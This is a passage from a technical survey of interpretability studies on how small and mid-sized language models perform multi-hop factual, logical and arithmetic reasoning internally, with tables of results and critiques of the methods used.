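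The looped model has about 28 million layer parameters, half as many as the ordinary one, yet it generalises better, so the ordinary model's weakness was clearly not a shortage of parameters. Size still had some effect among looped models. A version with only four layers, two of them distinct, reached about 10% when both facts were isolated, and deeper versions did better. But the deeper versions also had more parameters, so the comparison does not separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

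*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* keeps the ordinary architecture but changes the training data. Davide Venuto and Leonardo Venuto showed the model each single fact a second time, with a meaningless placeholder in front. The placeholder shifts the entity to the position where the bridge entity normally forms, and the relation to the usual position of the second relation. On a small graph of 200 entities, the model then reached full accuracy on questions that combine two isolated facts.

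The repair failed when the researchers gave the new format to isolated facts but not to practised ones, and it worked only partly when some isolated facts lacked it. Without any two-hop examples, the model could not answer even questions about practised facts. On the original graph of 2,000 entities, accuracy rose much more slowly and did not reach 100% before training ended.

It is unclear why the placeholder helps. The lower layers could still find the answer to a single fact in the new format, in which case training would put no more pressure on the upper layers to learn the lookup than before. The only evidence is test scores, which do not show whether the upper layers now look up isolated facts. Repeating the Xi'an team's attention-blocking test on this model would help settle that.

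### More hops need far more examples

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended the task to three and four hops. They trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on facts about 500 invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that chain these facts. Each person could have 20 kinds of relation to others. The table gives the smallest training set they tried that produced more than 80% accuracy on new questions.

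| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

Training on half as many four-hop questions gave an accuracy of only 6.3%. Each extra hop required about ten times as many questions, although the researchers did not test whether fewer than 20,000 would be enough for two hops. With half as many people and relations, the requirement grew more slowly. Three hops needed 5 times as many questions as the two-hop set, and four hops needed 20 times as many.

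The growth comes mainly from the number of possible relation combinations, which is $20^k$ for $k$ hops. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. It still had to chain four facts, but it saw a much larger share of the possible combinations.

They also looked inside the model that had learned four hops. For each question, they found another question that differed in only one of the intermediate people or the answer, and swapped in its hidden states one layer at a time. Changing the first intermediate person had the strongest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Later people in the chain mattered in deeper layers. The model was looking up one person after another, as the two-hop circuits do.

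Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ for such a task. If the attention pattern does not depend on the starting person, then for some sets of relations

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH},$$

where $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the width and $H$ the number of heads. With 16-bit values and the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the denominator is about 1.2 million. The bound grows in proportion to the number of hops, but it would not rule out four hops, or even a thousand, in a single layer. The layer-by-layer lookup is what the model learned, and the theorem does not show that so short a chain requires it.

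When the model learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and finally four-hop ones, it needed only 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing the easier questions with the harder ones helped much less. In the staged training, the circuit for early hops formed first, and later training built on it. Increasing model size did not remove the heavy demand for data, at least up to 770 million parameters.

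### From puzzles to general-purpose models

These experiments show that any minimum size for silent multi-step reasoning is very small. A 3B model has 2,500 times as many parameters as the model that finds paths in trees, and about 50 times as many as the two-hop models have in their layers. If a 3B model has no circuit for this kind of reasoning, the reason is probably not that it has too few parameters, unless its other tasks leave too few available.

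The training data is a much more likely obstacle. In the Ohio State experiment, a ratio of 7.2 meant that the model saw about 38% of all possible combinations of practised facts, and grokking took more than 1,000 passes over the data. Ordinary text combines facts far less systematically, and developers normally repeat it far fewer times. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of two-hop questions based on Wikipedia. Other researchers raised that ratio to 6.25 by adding artificial facts. Their model could then answer new questions about practised facts, but still not about isolated ones.

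The Xi'an team's own Wikidata experiment also needed unusually dense data. They built the dataset around the 100 best-connected people in Wikidata and kept only relation pairs with at least ten different answers. Their results show that looped models can learn from real facts, but they don't show that ordinary text would provide enough suitable examples.

A general-purpose model might still be trained on dense enough examples in some subjects. Pan and colleagues describe evidence that models grok different subjects at different times during large-scale training. A small released model could then have a working two-hop circuit for countries but none for years. This would be consistent with the gap between countries and years in SOCRATES, though that gap could have other causes.

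## Circuits for chained factual questions in released models

If training determines which subjects a model can chain facts about, a released model should show signs of a two-hop lookup on only some kinds of question. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, who later built SOCRATES, looked for such signs in Meta's older LLaMA-2 models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder.

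### Each hop in LLaMA-2, by size

Their first measure tests whether the model identifies the singer. They apply the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and record the log-probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They change the song to "Thriller", or the relation to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", and check whether the original wording gave the higher log-probability. If the description had no effect on the model's representation of the singer, the original would score higher about half the time.

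The second measure tests whether the model uses the singer's identity. Let $p_2$ be the model's output probabilities for the two-hop prompt and $p_1$ those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, so a higher score means more similar outputs. The researchers nudge the hidden state at the end of the description in the direction that raises Stevie Wonder's score fastest. If consistency rises too, they count the second hop as a success. Chance is again 50%. The comparison is with the model's own answer to the one-hop question, so the measure works even if the model has the mother's name wrong.

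The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test, at whichever layer had the highest share.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, subject changed | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, relation changed | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

Evidence for the first hop gets stronger with model size, but evidence for the second does not, and the difference is clearer when the question types are counted separately. When the subject was changed, 18 of the 52 types passed the first-hop test more than 80% of the time in the 7B model, compared with 34 in the 70B model. For the second hop, the number of types that passed that often fell from 10 to 5.

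One explanation is that larger models know more facts. Yang and colleagues gave every model the same prompts, whether or not it knew the facts. A 70B model can probably name the singers of more songs than a 7B model can, and that alone would raise its first-hop score but not its second-hop score. The results would then match the older finding that larger versions of GPT-3 knew more facts but were no better at combining them.

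Both tests also record only the direction of a change, so an intervention that barely raises consistency counts as much as one that changes the answer. Some of the recall also comes too late to be useful. In the 7B model, the first-hop score with the subject changed peaks in the last layer, where no later layer can use the hidden state. The second-hop score peaks one layer earlier, which leaves a single layer to get from Stevie Wonder to his mother. The second-hop score is also above chance in the middle layers, so the finding does not depend on that peak.

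In the 7B model, both tests succeeded in up to 46% of cases when the subject changed, compared with 25% by chance. But if the tests were unrelated, their peak success rates of 71% and 64% would lead both to succeed about 45% of the time. The comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers, but it gives little reason to think that prompts with a strong first hop also tend to have a strong second hop.

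Results differ widely between question types, which the averages don't show. In the 7B model, questions about who leads the country with a given national anthem passed the first-hop test up to 97% of the time and the second-hop test up to 84%. High rates also occur outside questions about countries. Questions about who founded the university a person attended passed the second-hop test 86% of the time. A 60% average would be misleading if some question types have a working circuit and others have none.

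### When the second hop starts too late

*Hopping Too Late* examines where each hop happens in the layers of six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, which a score above chance does not show. It uses prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

The researchers first removed some of the questions that a model could answer through a shortcut. If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or to "The spouse of Imagine is", they dropped the question for that model. They then compared questions that each model got right with questions that it got wrong despite answering both hops correctly on their own. Each group had a few hundred questions per model.

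They used Patchscopes to look for John Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Yoko Ono at the end of the prompt. The table gives the share of questions for which each name was readable and the average layer where it first appeared. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and the others have 32.

| Model | Model's answer | Bridge readable | First layer | Answer readable | First layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
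| Pythia 6.9B | Right | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Wrong | 78% | 4.9 | 65% | 13.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Right | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Wrong | 41% | 9.1 | 47% | 17.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Right | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | Wrong | 46% | 11.9 | 40% | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | Right | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | Wrong | 57% | 29.2 | 50% | 35.9 |

In every model, the bridge appears on average several layers before the answer, which is the order a two-hop circuit would produce. This order occurs in the two 7B-class models and the 8B model, so it does not require a 70B model.

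The bridge was also readable in many of the failures, and in Llama 3 8B it was readable equally often in successes and failures. The two groups differed mostly in how often the answer was readable. A model can therefore identify John Lennon, have stored who his spouse is, and still fail to answer the question.

The explanation in the paper's title is that the first hop finishes too late. By the time the model has identified John Lennon, the layers that hold facts about him may already have run. Llama 3 8B fits this explanation well, because the bridge appeared three layers later in its failures than in its successes. The other models fit less well. The delay was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures of Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA 2 13B.

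The researchers tested the explanation directly with a method they call back-patching. They take the hidden state at one position after a later layer, insert it at the same position in an earlier layer, and run the model from there. This gives the model extra steps without adding parameters or facts. If the later state encodes John Lennon, the early layers may be able to look up his spouse when they run again.

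At least one back-patch produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. This supports the explanation, but the figure is an upper limit. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer for each position, and the researchers counted a question as repaired if any pair worked. They could identify a working pair only because they knew the answer. With so many attempts, some successes could be luck, especially when the answer is a common name. A fair baseline would be how often at least one back-patch produces a particular wrong answer of the same kind, such as the spouse of another singer.

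Back-patching resembles the second pass through the same layers that repaired most two-hop failures in the Xi'an team's looped models. Those models learned to use the second pass, but the models in *Hopping Too Late* were never trained with late hidden states fed into early layers. Back-patching still helps them, which suggests that many failures come from where the model stores facts rather than from missing facts.

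### The Dallas circuit in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B

Back-patching shows that extra steps can help, but not that the model's answer depends on the bridge. Lindsey and colleagues ran a more specific test in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced Texas with California as the bridge, the model's answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento". They also found a path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Two later studies repeated parts of the experiment on open models of known size.

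The smaller model was Gemma 2 2B. Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features at the position of "Dallas", and a matching California group when they changed the city to Oakland. Suppressing the first group and strengthening the second had the following effect on the model's most likely next words:

| Next word | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |
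| San | Not in the top five | 11.2% |

The answer evidently depends on how the model represents the state. A model with only a direct link from Dallas to Austin would have kept answering "Austin", because "Dallas" was still in the prompt. But this result comes from one swap on one prompt. "San" also rose after the swap. It begins the names of San Francisco and San Diego, so the California features may promote Californian cities in general as well as helping the model find the capital.

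Arora and colleagues traced the same question through the ordinary neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as part of a set of 50 questions about state capitals. They kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's top five next tokens, except 12 they excluded by hand. For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Another language model had already written a short description of what activates each neuron, and the researchers picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

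Lindsey's team used transcoders and found matching groups in a different model, so the groups are unlikely to be an artifact of either method. Some of the individual neuron labels are imprecise. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state, as expected if a two-hop circuit loses the information about which state the question concerns.

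They report that changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, was enough to make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the full set of 50 questions. The changed activation stayed between zero and twice its normal value. On the Dallas question, the model would answer "Texas". Models with about a billion parameters often make this mistake without any intervention, as when they name Denmark as the capital of Hamlet's country. Perhaps these models find the bridge but don't promote the requested kind of answer strongly enough to displace it. Measuring the equivalent neurons in a 1B model, on questions it gets right and wrong, would test this.

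These interventions do not show whether the models look up the capital of Texas or add up separate cues. If some components promoted everything Texan and others promoted all state capitals, suppressing the Texas components would leave the capitals of other states as answers, and weakening the capital components would leave "Texas". Arora and colleagues saw both results. The swap in Gemma 2 2B is ambiguous in the same way.

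The interventions also don't rule out a direct path like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the swap, Gemma 2 2B still gave "Austin" a probability of 8.7%, which could come from a direct path or from Texas features that the researchers missed. The labelled diagram for Llama 3.1 8B leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons, and a direct path could run through those.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

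Most of this work uses two-hop questions. With longer chains, the order of the hops can look very different. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied questions with two, three and four hops in Llama 3 8B and GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021. It used Patchscopes to find the first layer where each name in the chain becomes readable, both at the last token of the subject and at the end of the question.

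If a model resolves one hop after another, the first bridge should be readable at the subject before the answer is readable at the end of the question. The table gives the average layers at which each becomes readable for questions the model answered correctly, along with the model's compositionality gap, calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Hops | Compositionality gap | First bridge readable | Answer readable |
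|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 56% | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 73% | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 81% | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 41% | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 59% | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 59% | 5.61 | 4.24 |

In Llama 3, the answer to a four-hop question appears at layer 4.24 on average, before the first bridge (the result of the first lookup), which appears at layer 5.61. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. This order is hard to reconcile with the model completing the four lookups in sequence.

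On these averages, the inversion occurs in only one of the six rows. Two-hop questions show the expected order in both models. In Llama 3 8B, the answer follows the bridge by 5.5 layers, close to the 4.6 layers reported in *Hopping Too Late*, which used different questions.

Individual questions vary more than the averages suggest. Among Llama 3's correctly answered questions for which both names were readable, the answer became readable strictly before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. The usual order for two hops is therefore only a tendency. The earlier study also found weak evidence of this. At the end of the prompt, where the second hop should take place, Llama 3 8B's answer became readable at layer 13.5 on average and the bridge at layer 14.3. These averages cover different sets of questions, so they do not prove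 that the order reversed in any single question.

Liu and colleagues propose an account they call recall-and-extract. In early layers, MLPs recall many facts related to the words read so far, including facts that belong to later hops. Attention in deeper layers then extracts whatever is relevant to the answer. The model can reach an answer by several routes at once, and its probability is roughly

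$$P(e_n) \approx P(\text{chain})\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(e_i \mid e_{i-1}, r_i) \;+\; P(\text{direct})\,P(e_n \mid \text{direct}) \;+\; \dots$$

Here $e_0$ is the subject, $e_n$ is the answer, and $r_i$ is the relation for hop $i$. The first term covers hop-by-hop lookup, and the second covers recalling the answer directly from the question.

This is a reason direct recall could matter more in long chains. If each lookup succeeds 80% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed is 64% for two hops and 41% for four. Direct recall doesn't depend on a series of lookups, so its share of the total can grow. But the formula only describes the proposal. Liu and colleagues do not estimate how often a model takes each route, and direct recall could also become less accurate as questions get longer.

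They argue that their account also explains back-patching, because a late hidden state would add answer-related information to layers that had recalled too little of it. The 66% figure therefore fits both their account and the idea that the second hop starts too late.

### Could the early answer be a guess?

Even if an answer is readable at layer 4, the model may not have computed it by then, because the guess could come from the decoder. With Patchscopes, the model may fill in a common name when an early state contains little information. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such outputs often include countries and cities, which can match the right name by coincidence.

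Looking for the earliest layer makes the result more sensitive to chance, because a single lucky match determines it. Suppose an uninformative state yields the right answer in 2% of attempts. With three attempts per layer, the decoder would find the answer somewhere in the first five layers for 26% of questions. Bridges would also get lucky matches, but answers would get more if long chains tend to start with a less famous name and end in a country or a capital. An inversion could then appear without any early recall.

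To reduce this noise, the researchers compared each output with the question and discarded the 90% that were least similar, either across all questions or within each one. In Llama 3's three-hop questions, the answer was readable at the subject's position by layer 2.63 without filtering, earlier than any bridge, but only by layer 6.79 with filtering within each question. The four-hop inversion remained, but the gap shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 with one filter and 0.8 with the other.

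Filtering by similarity cannot remove a plausible guess, because the name of a country resembles any question about countries. A better control would check whether Patchscopes also decodes the answer to a different question of the same type. If it decoded the wrong country as early and as often as the right one, the early readings would contain no information about the question asked. Liu and colleagues report no such control, so the inversion could still be partly or wholly a decoding artefact.

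Their causal experiment is more informative. They add noise to the subject's embedding, save the resulting activations, and insert them one at a time into a normal run. They measure the effect of each insertion as the drop in the probability of the right answer. The saved and normal activations differ only because of the change to the subject, so inserting them should hardly affect an answer that the model guessed from the type of question alone.

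In GPT-J, changing the early layers at the end of the question had a stronger effect than changing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. Some information about the subject must therefore have reached the end early and influenced the answer. This could be direct recall, although the experiment does not show what the information was. In Llama 3 8B, changing the early layers at the end had a much weaker effect than changing them at the subject.

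Llama 3 has the inverted averages but relies little on its early states at the end of the question. GPT-J relies more on its early states there but has no inverted average. The causal result is therefore evidence for a direct route in GPT-J, the weaker model, but it does not show that Llama 3 uses the early answer that Patchscopes detected.

A model that guesses the answer early could still use a sequential circuit. Tokens cannot attend to later tokens, so nothing computed at the end of the question can affect the lookup at the subject. The model could have a tentative answer at layer 4, find the first bridge at layer 6, and then use the slower sequential route to confirm or replace the guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku has both routes, which makes this more plausible than pure lookup or pure recall.

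### What 7B and 8B models hold before they answer

If small models can often recall an answer directly, that answer might be readable from their hidden states before they write anything. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained linear probes to predict the correct option in multiple-choice questions from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

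On two tests that mostly require knowledge, the probes became more accurate in the middle and late layers of all three models. On LogiQA, a logic test, and MathQA, a set of maths problems, probe accuracy in two of the models stayed near the baseline of always choosing the most common option. In the third, Qwen2.5-7B, the probe reached 46% on LogiQA, 18 points above that baseline, and 35% on MathQA, 11 points above it.

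These tests have no labelled bridge, so they provide no direct evidence about two-hop circuits. They suggest that an easily accessible answer before the model starts writing is more typical of recall than of reasoning, and that models of similar size differ. When the probe found no answer, it could have missed one in a form it could not read, or the model might not have computed one at all. The differences between knowledge and reasoning tests persisted when the researchers swapped the prompt formats, so the format is an unlikely cause.

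Another of their controls is relevant to layer-order inversion. In Qwen2.5-7B, they measured the share of hidden-state values close to zero at the last token in the first four layers, and ranked 24 tests by the result. When they added "Answer:" to the end of every prompt, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.37 with the original. This measure is different from readability, but the result is a reason to be careful with any pattern in the early layers at the last token. Repeating the inversion experiment with several endings for each question would show whether the pattern depends on the final words.

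Wang and colleagues also compared scores across 16 models, the smallest with 2 billion parameters. Within model families, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size than reasoning scores, and Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B already had competitive reasoning scores. This resembles the pattern in LLaMA-2, where evidence for recalling the bridge grew with size but evidence for using it did not. The resemblance is loose because these scores cover many kinds of reasoning and training also differs between sizes.

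### How the studies do on the five tests

The table applies the five tests for a clear circuit to the studies that looked for a bridge. The study by Wang and colleagues has no bridge and does not intervene on hidden states, so it passes none of the tests.

| Study and models | Bridge readable | Swap changes answer | Circuit alone is enough | Many prompts | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
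| Yang and colleagues, LLaMA-2 7B to 70B | Partly | Partly, by a nudge | Not tested | Strong for some types only | Not tested |
| *Hopping Too Late*, 6.9B to 70B | In 41% to 78% of cases | Back-patching, no swap | Not tested | Yes, with exceptions | Some shortcuts removed |
| Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Not established | Not tested |
| Hanna and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | Yes | Yes | Not tested | One prompt | Not tested |
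| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Partly, by suppression | Not shown for this circuit | One neuron, 50 questions | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B | Yes, but order varies | Noise, no swap | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |

The best evidence that a bridge entity causally affects a small model's answer comes from Gemma 2 2B, but it is also the narrowest in scope. The studies with thousands of prompts used much weaker interventions. Arora and colleagues achieved near-perfect faithfulness, but for subject-verb agreement rather than state capitals, so their result does not fill the gap.

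One experiment could cover most of the missing tests. Researchers could take the shortcut-filtered country questions in SOCRATES that Gemma 2 2B answers correctly, swap one country's features for another's, and count how often the answer changes to the right one for the new country. Asking for both the capital and the national anthem after the same swap would show whether the model looks up the answer or adds up separate cues. If the swaps worked for most countries and both relations, a 2B model would have a general two-hop circuit for countries, but if they worked only for famous pairs such as Texas and California, the Dallas result would be a special case.

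## Circuits for logic and arithmetic in released models

Questions about singers and countries depend on facts in a model's weights, so a memorised association could always explain a right answer. Logic puzzles largely avoid this problem because the prompt contains every fact the model needs. The names are random letters, so the model can't have memorised the links between them.

### A puzzle with two rules

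*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. In one of its puzzles, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A and D are true, B is false, and the models must find the truth value of C. Given a few solved examples in the prompt, the models wrote a short proof and then the answer. For this puzzle, the proof should start with A being true, cite the first rule, and conclude that C is true.

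The researchers studied the models' internal computation just before the models wrote the first letter of the proof. To start with "A", a model has to find the rule that ends in C, find the facts about A and B, and pick the fact that proves C, all in one forward pass. The rest of the proof is easier, and when a model got an "or" puzzle wrong, its first letter was wrong.

Gemma-2-9B solved about 83% of the "or" puzzles and Mistral-7B about 70%. Both did worse when the rule contained "and", so the researchers studied only the "or" version in these two models. Mistral-7B correctly answered 96% of the questions about the simple rule, "D implies E", so most of its mistakes came from the rule with two conditions.

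### Four groups of attention heads

To find the circuit, Hong and colleagues changed one letter in the prompt, so that the question asked about E instead of C. The proof should then start with D instead of A. They patched one attention head at a time and measured how far the model's preference moved from one letter to the other. Nearly all the MLPs had little effect. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 of the 672 heads formed the circuit, in four groups:

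| Group | Heads | Layers | Where the main head attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 4 | 19 to 23 | Over 85% on the C in "A or B implies C" |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 20 to 24 | About 50% on the C in the question |
| Fact-processing | 4 | 24 to 26 | About 60% on "A is true" |
| Decision | 2 | 28 to 30 | About 80% on the letter A |

Starting from the C in the question, the rule-locating heads attend back to the rule that ends in C and store information about it at the question's position. The rule-moving heads copy this information to the last position in the prompt, where the model will produce the first letter of its answer. The fact-processing heads use this information to find the relevant fact, and the decision heads pick out the letter A and raise its score.

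The evidence for these roles comes from patching parts of each head separately. A head computes a query at the position it writes to, and a key and a value at every position it can read from. The match between query and key determines where the head attends, and the value is the information it copies. For the rule-moving heads, changing the values had a large effect and changing the queries or keys did not. These heads therefore attend to the question's letter regardless of which letter it is, and copy the information there. For the other three groups, the queries mattered most, so where these heads attend depends on the question.

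Two further experiments tested the roles of specific heads. In the first, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which left the right answer unchanged but moved the rule about C to a different place in the prompt. Inserting the keys from the swapped prompt should therefore mislead the heads that locate the rule, and these heads did show the largest effects. In the second, on Mistral-7B, the researchers made A false and B true, so that the proof should start with B. Inserting the keys for the new facts into one small group of heads, including two fact-processing heads, moved the model about a third of the way to the new answer, far more than any other group of keys did.

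### Is the circuit enough?

To test the circuit alone, Hong and colleagues used a sufficiency score, which is similar to faithfulness. They let only the circuit's heads respond to the actual question and froze all the other heads at their activations from the prompt with the other question. If $\Delta$ is the model's normal preference for the right letter over the alternative, and $\Delta_C$ is its preference with everything outside circuit $C$ frozen, the score is

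$$\text{sufficiency}(C) = \frac{\Delta_C}{\Delta}.$$

A score of 1 again means a full match, and −1 means the model prefers the answer to the other question just as strongly. The researchers then repeated the test, leaving each group out of the circuit in turn, to check that every group is necessary.

| Heads free to respond | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Whole circuit | 0.98 | 0.94 |
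| Circuit without rule-locating heads | −1.02 | −0.97 |
| Circuit without rule-moving heads | −0.99 | −0.40 |
| Circuit without fact-processing heads | −0.25 | 0.17 |
| Circuit without decision heads | −0.89 | −1.11 |

A few heads are enough to change the answer in both models. Removing the rule-locating or decision heads makes the circuit useless. Removing the fact-processing heads does less damage, and in Gemma-2-9B the output still slightly favors the right letter.

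This is probably because the test compares A with D, which belong to different rules. A circuit that found the right rule but couldn't tell A from B might still favour A over D. Mistral-7B makes most of its mistakes when choosing between A and B, and the high sufficiency scores provide little evidence about that choice. The experiment that swapped the truth of A and B tests it directly, but no single group of heads had more than a partial effect in that experiment.

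The test also leaves out much of the model. The MLPs ran as usual, and the two prompts are identical up to the question, so both runs included whatever the model had computed about the rules and facts by then. The circuit explains how the model responds to the question once it has represented the rules and facts.

Even so, this circuit meets more of the five tests for a clear circuit than any of the circuits for factual questions. It holds across many random puzzles, its parts respond to swaps as predicted, and it nearly reproduces the behaviour on its own. Its main weakness is that the researchers inferred the intermediate results mostly from where the heads attend, without decoding them from the hidden states. Each puzzle also takes only one rule to solve, so the circuit carries out several lookups in sequence but does not use one conclusion to derive another.

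### Other logical rules, without a written proof

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covered more kinds of logic, testing Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on 11 types of rule. A prompt might state that A is true and B is false, define C as "not A or not B", and ask for C. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. In about half the puzzles, they first had to work out an intermediate value.

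The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with an average, one layer at a time, to see which layers depend on that part. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the facts did the most damage in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers, and the question in the late layers. The same order appeared in the other three models, and also when the expression came before the facts. In puzzles with an intermediate value, the later stages spread over more layers but stayed in the same order.

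Both studies find that the models handle different parts of a puzzle in a regular order across their layers, but they differ on when this processing starts. Hong and colleagues call their models lazy because the models do little with the rules and facts until they have read the question. Chen and colleagues could push Qwen3-8B towards the right answer by patching the last token of the expression, which comes before the question. The model must already have combined the facts with the expression by then.

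The design of the puzzles might explain this difference. With two rules in the prompt, a model can't select the relevant one until it processes the question. Many of Chen and colleagues' puzzles define only one expression, so a model could start using it before the question. Adding a second, irrelevant expression to those puzzles would test this explanation.

The evidence is also stronger for some models than for others. Chen and colleagues studied only puzzles that a model answered correctly both before and after a change that reversed the answer. Random guessing would pass this check 25% of the time. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B passed 75% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 38%, and Mistral-7B 35%. Llama and Mistral could therefore have guessed the answers to many of the puzzles used to study them.

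### Choosing the next step in a written deduction

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied longer deductions, which require a model to apply several rules in turn. They gave Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 (a 14B model from Microsoft) puzzles with 8 to 18 rules and facts. The models had to write out each step in a fixed notation, listing the facts used, naming a rule and stating the new fact that follows.

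Most tokens in these solutions were easy to predict. The models' predictions were uncertain mainly at three points in each step: which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. To choose the first fact, a model has to find one that it has already established and that some rule can use. That fact must also come next in the search order used in the solved examples.

For each decision, the researchers made pairs of prompts that differed only in what should determine the choice, such as one condition of a rule. They then patched individual attention heads. In all four models, the heads that read facts and rules tended to be in earlier layers than the heads that made the choices. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching a single head raised the average probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

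Disabling the most important heads for all three decisions, about 3% of the total, cut the share of correct steps to nearly zero in every model, from about 65% in Qwen3-8B and 50% in Llama 3.1 8B. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less harm. The heads also mattered on two established logic tests, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Phi-4's scores there fell to 44.6% and 29.2%, slightly below what guessing would give. It still wrote its solutions in the right format, but the steps no longer made sense.

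As in Hong and colleagues' results, a small share of the heads has a large effect, and heads that gather information come before heads that make a choice. But these results don't show that the heads specialise in logic. Disabling all three groups also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, substantially and by much more than disabling random heads did. The researchers disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero, which can cause unrelated damage. Heads that matter equally for some other task would be a fairer control than random heads.

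Qwen3-4B has the same broad arrangement of reading and choosing heads as the larger models, so this arrangement does not require 7 billion parameters.

### Two explanations of how models add

Children learn a correct procedure for arithmetic at school, so researchers can ask whether models follow it. Two studies of models with about 6 to 8 billion parameters suggest that the models add in other ways.

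Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that models combine many narrow rules of thumb to do arithmetic. In a made-up example, a model computing 38 + 47 might have one MLP neuron that is active when the answer is in the eighties, another when it ends in 5, and a third when the first number is between 30 and 40. Each neuron raises the scores of many possible answers, and 85 scores highest because the most neurons raise its score. Pythia-2.8B similarly adds up several weak cues to name the country of the Colosseum.

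Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more systematic method. They report that models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like the hands of clocks. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at the angle $\theta_n = 2\pi n/T$. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

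On a circle with period 10, 38 is at position 8 and 47 is at position 7. Moving 7 places on from 8 wraps around to position 5, so the sum ends in 5. On a circle with period 100, the two numbers are 38% and 47% of the way round, which add up to 85%. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, so it gives the approximate size of the sum, but a small error could turn 85 into 84 or 86. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, which therefore gives the last digit more reliably.

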